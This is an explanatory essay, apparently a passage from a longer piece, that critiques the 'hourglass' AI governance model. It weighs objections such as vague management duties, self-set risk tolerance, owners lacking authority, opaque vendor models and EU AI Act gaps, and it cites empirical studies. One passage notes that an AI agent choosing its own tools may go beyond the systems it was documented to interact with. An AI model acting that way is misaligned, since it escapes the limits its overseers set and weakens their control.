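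Birkstedt, who co-wrote the hourglass paper, has since studied how organizations differ in their approach to AI governance. In his doctoral dissertation, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2024), he examined providers of AI-assisted services in high-risk fields and found four approaches, which he called differentiating, pragmatic, risk-taking and disinterested. He identified seven influences on an organization's choice, including regulation, customers' expectations and the number of AI systems it runs. The dissertation provides some of the comparative research that the hourglass paper called for, but it does not evaluate the hourglass model.

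Birkstedt also wrote that AI had no governance models comparable to COBIT, a widely used framework for governing information technology. He was presumably setting a high bar, since ISO 42001 had been available for almost a year. Still, nearly two years after the hourglass model was revised, he did not present it as AI's counterpart to COBIT, though he had helped to write it.

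## What are the main objections, and can the model meet them?

Few researchers seem to have criticized the hourglass model by name. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) mentions it and adds environmental limits that it lacks. *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies* (Schneider, Abraham and Meske, 2024) groups it with works that cover a single aspect of governance. The other main objections follow from the model's text or from research on governance frameworks in general.

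### The middle layer has the least detail

The hourglass model is meant to translate principles into procedures, but Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the organizational layer, where managers do much of that work, in a few paragraphs with no numbered tasks. None of the 67 tasks requires management to state its values or declare a risk tolerance, although most of the tasks depend on both. For example, if a bank's management never decides how much unequal treatment it will tolerate, the owner of its loan-scoring system has to guess.

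This objection comes from the text, and the paper partly concedes it by calling its account of the links between layers an initial sketch. In the model's defence, the task list includes some organizational work under another heading, namely the Head of AI's duties in component G (T57 to T59).

There was also little research on which to base the model. Birkstedt and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the hourglass paper, reviewed 68 articles on AI governance published up to 2021. Sixty-one were conceptual and only three were empirical. They concluded that researchers knew little about how organizations implement AI governance and had not worked out its processes in enough detail. That explains why the middle layer is thin, but an organization still has to work out the missing details.

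Thuis and Levina (2025) studied a European telecommunications company for three years, and their paper, *Striving for Responsible AI*, gives some idea of what the missing detail might look like. The company created a governance officer and an ethical council. It also saw a platform for developing AI as a key part of its governance, but staff often did their governance work in simpler, unofficial tools. Frequent model review meetings, community workshops and self-regulating standards helped connect policy with daily work.

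This evidence comes from only one company, but it suggests that a bank could assign all 67 tasks, build software to track them, and still fail to put its policy into practice. The hourglass model allows for regular discussion, and some tasks already involve lawyers or ethics advisers. A standing meeting where managers and developers review actual systems would be a sensible addition.

### A company can set itself an easy test

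Of the 67 task descriptions, 44 refer to the organization's own risk tolerance, usually together with its values. A company that declared a high risk tolerance and few values could complete most of these tasks while changing very little. This objection follows from the text, particularly the appendix, which describes the framework as value-agnostic.

The reply rests mostly on the other 23 tasks, which include the assessments of harm, fundamental rights and discrimination (T40 to T43) and nearly all the compliance tasks (T60 to T66). These tasks require the organization to consider rules it did not write and the system's effects on people. For example, a lender can't declare that it tolerates illegal discrimination, because T43 requires the system's outputs to comply with non-discrimination law.

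This works well for illegal conduct, and less well for harmful conduct that is legal. Suppose a lender uses AI to steer people towards the most expensive loan it may legally sell them. Under T40, the lender would have to consider the harm to borrowers and the effect on the distribution of wealth. Under T44, it would have to plan how to eliminate the harm or, failing that, reduce it, mitigate its effects and manage what remains. But T44's criteria for the plan also include the lender's own values and risk tolerance, so the lender could study the harm carefully and still go ahead.

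T67, the regular compliance review, has a smaller problem. The task is to check whether compliance processes align with the organization's values and risk tolerance, but it doesn't mention the law. The wording was probably carried over from other tasks, since the paper assumes throughout that organizations use AI lawfully. An organization that adopts the list should just correct the wording.

Adding numerical limits would not be enough. In Catapang's framework, software blocks a release when a measurement crosses a threshold, but Catapang acknowledges that organizations might set permissive thresholds to avoid being blocked, and suggests written reasons for each threshold and independent review as safeguards. The hourglass model would particularly benefit from independent review, because the AI System Owner is currently responsible for choosing the metrics, approving the system and monitoring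 the results.

### The person responsible may lack the power to act

A framework can name the person who should respond to a problem, but it can't give that person a budget or the authority to stop a profitable system. The evidence for this objection comes from research on a different framework, the US standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the NIST framework in a simulated lending company. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, answer as an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager or a system owner. Each answer concerned one of two systems, either a conventional model that scores lending risk or a language-model "copilot" that helps staff assess applications. It also concerned one of three problems: a weakly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected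 group, or staff relying too heavily on the system as its use drifted. They collected five answers for each of the 24 combinations, and a language model scored all 120 against a fixed rubric.

All 120 answers earned full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable local work and identifying who was responsible for what. The scorer then judged whether this work would improve the company's ability to notice problems, make decisions and correct mistakes. All 30 answers from the enterprise executive passed this test, as did 18 of 30 from the line executive, but only six from the middle manager and three from the system owner did. Of the 120 answers, 22 earned full credit for plausibly reducing a risk.

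The study included no real employees, covered one industry, and used scoring that nobody had validated against real organizations. The rubric also partly created the difference between roles, because it rewarded answers that connected a problem to someone with authority, and executives already have authority. Simons and Broniatowski interpret the result as evidence about where authority lies, not about who reasons best. The study is more useful for describing how a framework might fail than for estimating how often that happens.

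This possible failure matters a lot for the hourglass model because the model relies heavily on the AI System Owner. A company can take seriously T55's call for adequate authority and resources by appointing someone senior, as the invented bank did with its head of consumer lending. But that manager may know less about the scorer's daily use and would lose business by suspending it. The task list doesn't cover bonuses, sales targets or protection for staff who report problems.

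Another option is to put a committee above the owners. For *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms*, Beulen and Dans (2026) interviewed 23 chief data officers and concluded that an AI steering committee was currently the most important governance mechanism. One interviewee objected that shared responsibility leaves nobody answerable, and another doubted that committees suit firms with revenue below €250 million. A larger organization could keep the hourglass model's named owners and give a committee the power to overrule them.

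### Buyers often can't see inside the system

The appendix describes the task list as relevant to organizations that develop AI in-house, but also offers it as a guide for any organization. According to Schneider and colleagues, most companies that deploy generative AI rely on models from outside providers because training one is extremely expensive. A bank that uses an outside provider's model can't inspect the training data or find out exactly what changed in an update.

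The hourglass model partly allows for this. An organization should register algorithms, document their uses and assign owners "to the extent possible" (T17, T19 and T56), and the full algorithm risk assessment depends on having access (T41). These clauses are realistic but set no minimum. If a vendor discloses nothing, the bank can say it has done all it could. T27 provides the real protection by letting the bank refuse an algorithm it knows too little about.

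*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that the problem may get worse as regulation grows. It proposes that organizations respond to new rules by adding committees, policies and reports while control over the technology shifts to vendors and cloud companies, which leaves organizations accountable for systems they can no longer fully control. The paper presents this as a theory to be tested, offers no data of its own and does not discuss the hourglass model. It still gives buyers useful advice, which is to negotiate audit rights, access to models and independent validation, and to give their governance staff a veto. The hourglass model includes approval decisions that can serve as a veto, but it has no task for negotiating a vendor's contract.

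Schneider and colleagues' literature review cites the hourglass paper, alongside works on the ethics of generative AI, as an example of research that doesn't treat organizational governance as a whole. This criticism is hard to accept because the model covers ownership, data, monitoring and law as well as ethics. Their main argument is stronger. They argue that users can change what a generative AI system does by writing new instructions, so an organization can't fully define in advance what it has to govern.

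For example, a marketing employee might write a prompt that summarizes news articles, improve it over several weeks and share it as a small application. No development project starts, so nothing prompts the Head of AI to enter the application in the register. Such use may be common. Schneider and colleagues cite a survey of 48,000 people in which more than 44% reported using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies.

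The hourglass model's regular health checks are a reasonable answer for systems the organization knows about, since they cover both uses and users (T11). But noticing a new use is easier than correcting it. In the simulated lending company, the NIST framework fully fitted the conventional model in all 60 answers, but the copilot in only 33 of 60. When the problem was drifting use of the copilot, none of the 20 answers earned full credit for reducing the risk.

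AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, add to this problem. T5 requires an organization to document which other AI systems a system is meant to interact with, but an agent that chooses its own tools may go beyond that list. Beulen and Dans nevertheless found that chief data officers wanted familiar kinds of governance applied more rigorously, rather than a wholly new kind. In a workshop, 31 of them rated greater business involvement 5.8 out of 7 and more work on looking after models and data 5.4. These ratings fit the hourglass model's emphasis on owners.

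The study also recommends better software for governing agents, though workshop participants rated using AI for this purpose only 4.5. The interviewees also disagreed about human control. One wanted everyone who interacts with an AI system to be able to reverse its decisions, while another wanted to keep people out of the process as much as possible because of the cost. The participants were all data executives, and the authors recruited the interviewees through their own professional network. Their opinions give some reason to keep the hourglass model's basic roles for agents but don't show that those roles will be enough.

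### Environmental harm has no limit

Catapang builds on several frameworks, including the hourglass model, and adds an "Eco gate", a check that can stop a release if its expected carbon emissions or water use exceed the organization's budget, even if the system is accurate and fair. In one example, a chatbot answers 20 million queries a month under a budget of 50 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per million queries, which gives a monthly limit of 1,000 kg. If the chatbot exceeds its budget, the operator has to make it more efficient, for instance by sending simpler queries to a smaller model.

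The hourglass model covers environmental harm only in general terms. T40 includes the environment in the first assessment, and T44 requires a plan to reduce adverse impacts, but no task mentions energy, carbon or water. T40 also suggests that industrial systems with no direct effect on people or the environment will probably do little harm, so an assessor could easily overlook the electricity a system uses.

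An organization can fix this without changing the model's structure by choosing emissions as an impact metric (T45), setting an alarm threshold (T46) and having the owner act when the system exceeds it (T47). The organization would choose its own limit, as it would with Catapang's budgets. Catapang reports no results from using the Eco gate and warns that estimates of emissions and water use can be very uncertain. A bank that runs its chatbot on another company's servers may have little to measure.

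### The law has changed since the authors checked it

When Mäntymäki and colleagues checked the model against the 2021 draft AI Act, they started from the model's elements rather than the Act's duties. This approach can show that a task has some basis in the law, but it can miss a legal duty that no task covers. For example, the draft required human oversight of high-risk systems, but none of the model's 67 tasks requires an organization to appoint people who can override a system's outputs.

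The compliance tasks partly answer this objection, because they require the organization to find out which laws apply (T60), have its lawyers analyse them (T61) and watch for changes (T63). An organization that does this properly will discover the duties that the list omits, but it can't treat the other tasks as a summary of the Act.

The final Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it covers the hypothetical bank's loan scorer. The table compares some duties in the 2024 text with the closest tasks in the model.

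| Duty in the 2024 text | Nearest tasks | What the tasks leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Certain users of high-risk systems, including lenders, assess the impact on fundamental rights | T40, T42 | Notifying the authorities of the results |
| People with the necessary training and authority oversee high-risk systems | T50, T55 | Appointing people to supervise and override outputs |
| Organizations report serious incidents | T47, T66 | Any report to a vendor or public authority |
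| Users of high-risk systems keep the logs under their control for at least six months | T10, T15 | How long to keep logs |
| Organizations ensure that staff know enough about AI | None | Staff training, which the paper mentions only in the organizational layer |

The first row reflects well on the model. The 2021 draft did not require users to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but T42 included such an assessment before the law required one. Most of the other gaps are easy to fill, and a bank may already have procedures for training and for reporting incidents.

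The larger change is that providers of general-purpose AI models have had new duties since August 2025. They must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties fall mainly on providers, but they also help buyers. A bank that builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model should receive information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which it can review under T27. Providers must also document their models' energy use, but this information is for regulators and the bank may not see it.

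The timetable has been less stable than the duties. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start of most requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. If the bank had copied the original date into its project plan, the AI System Owner would be responsible under T63 for noticing the change.
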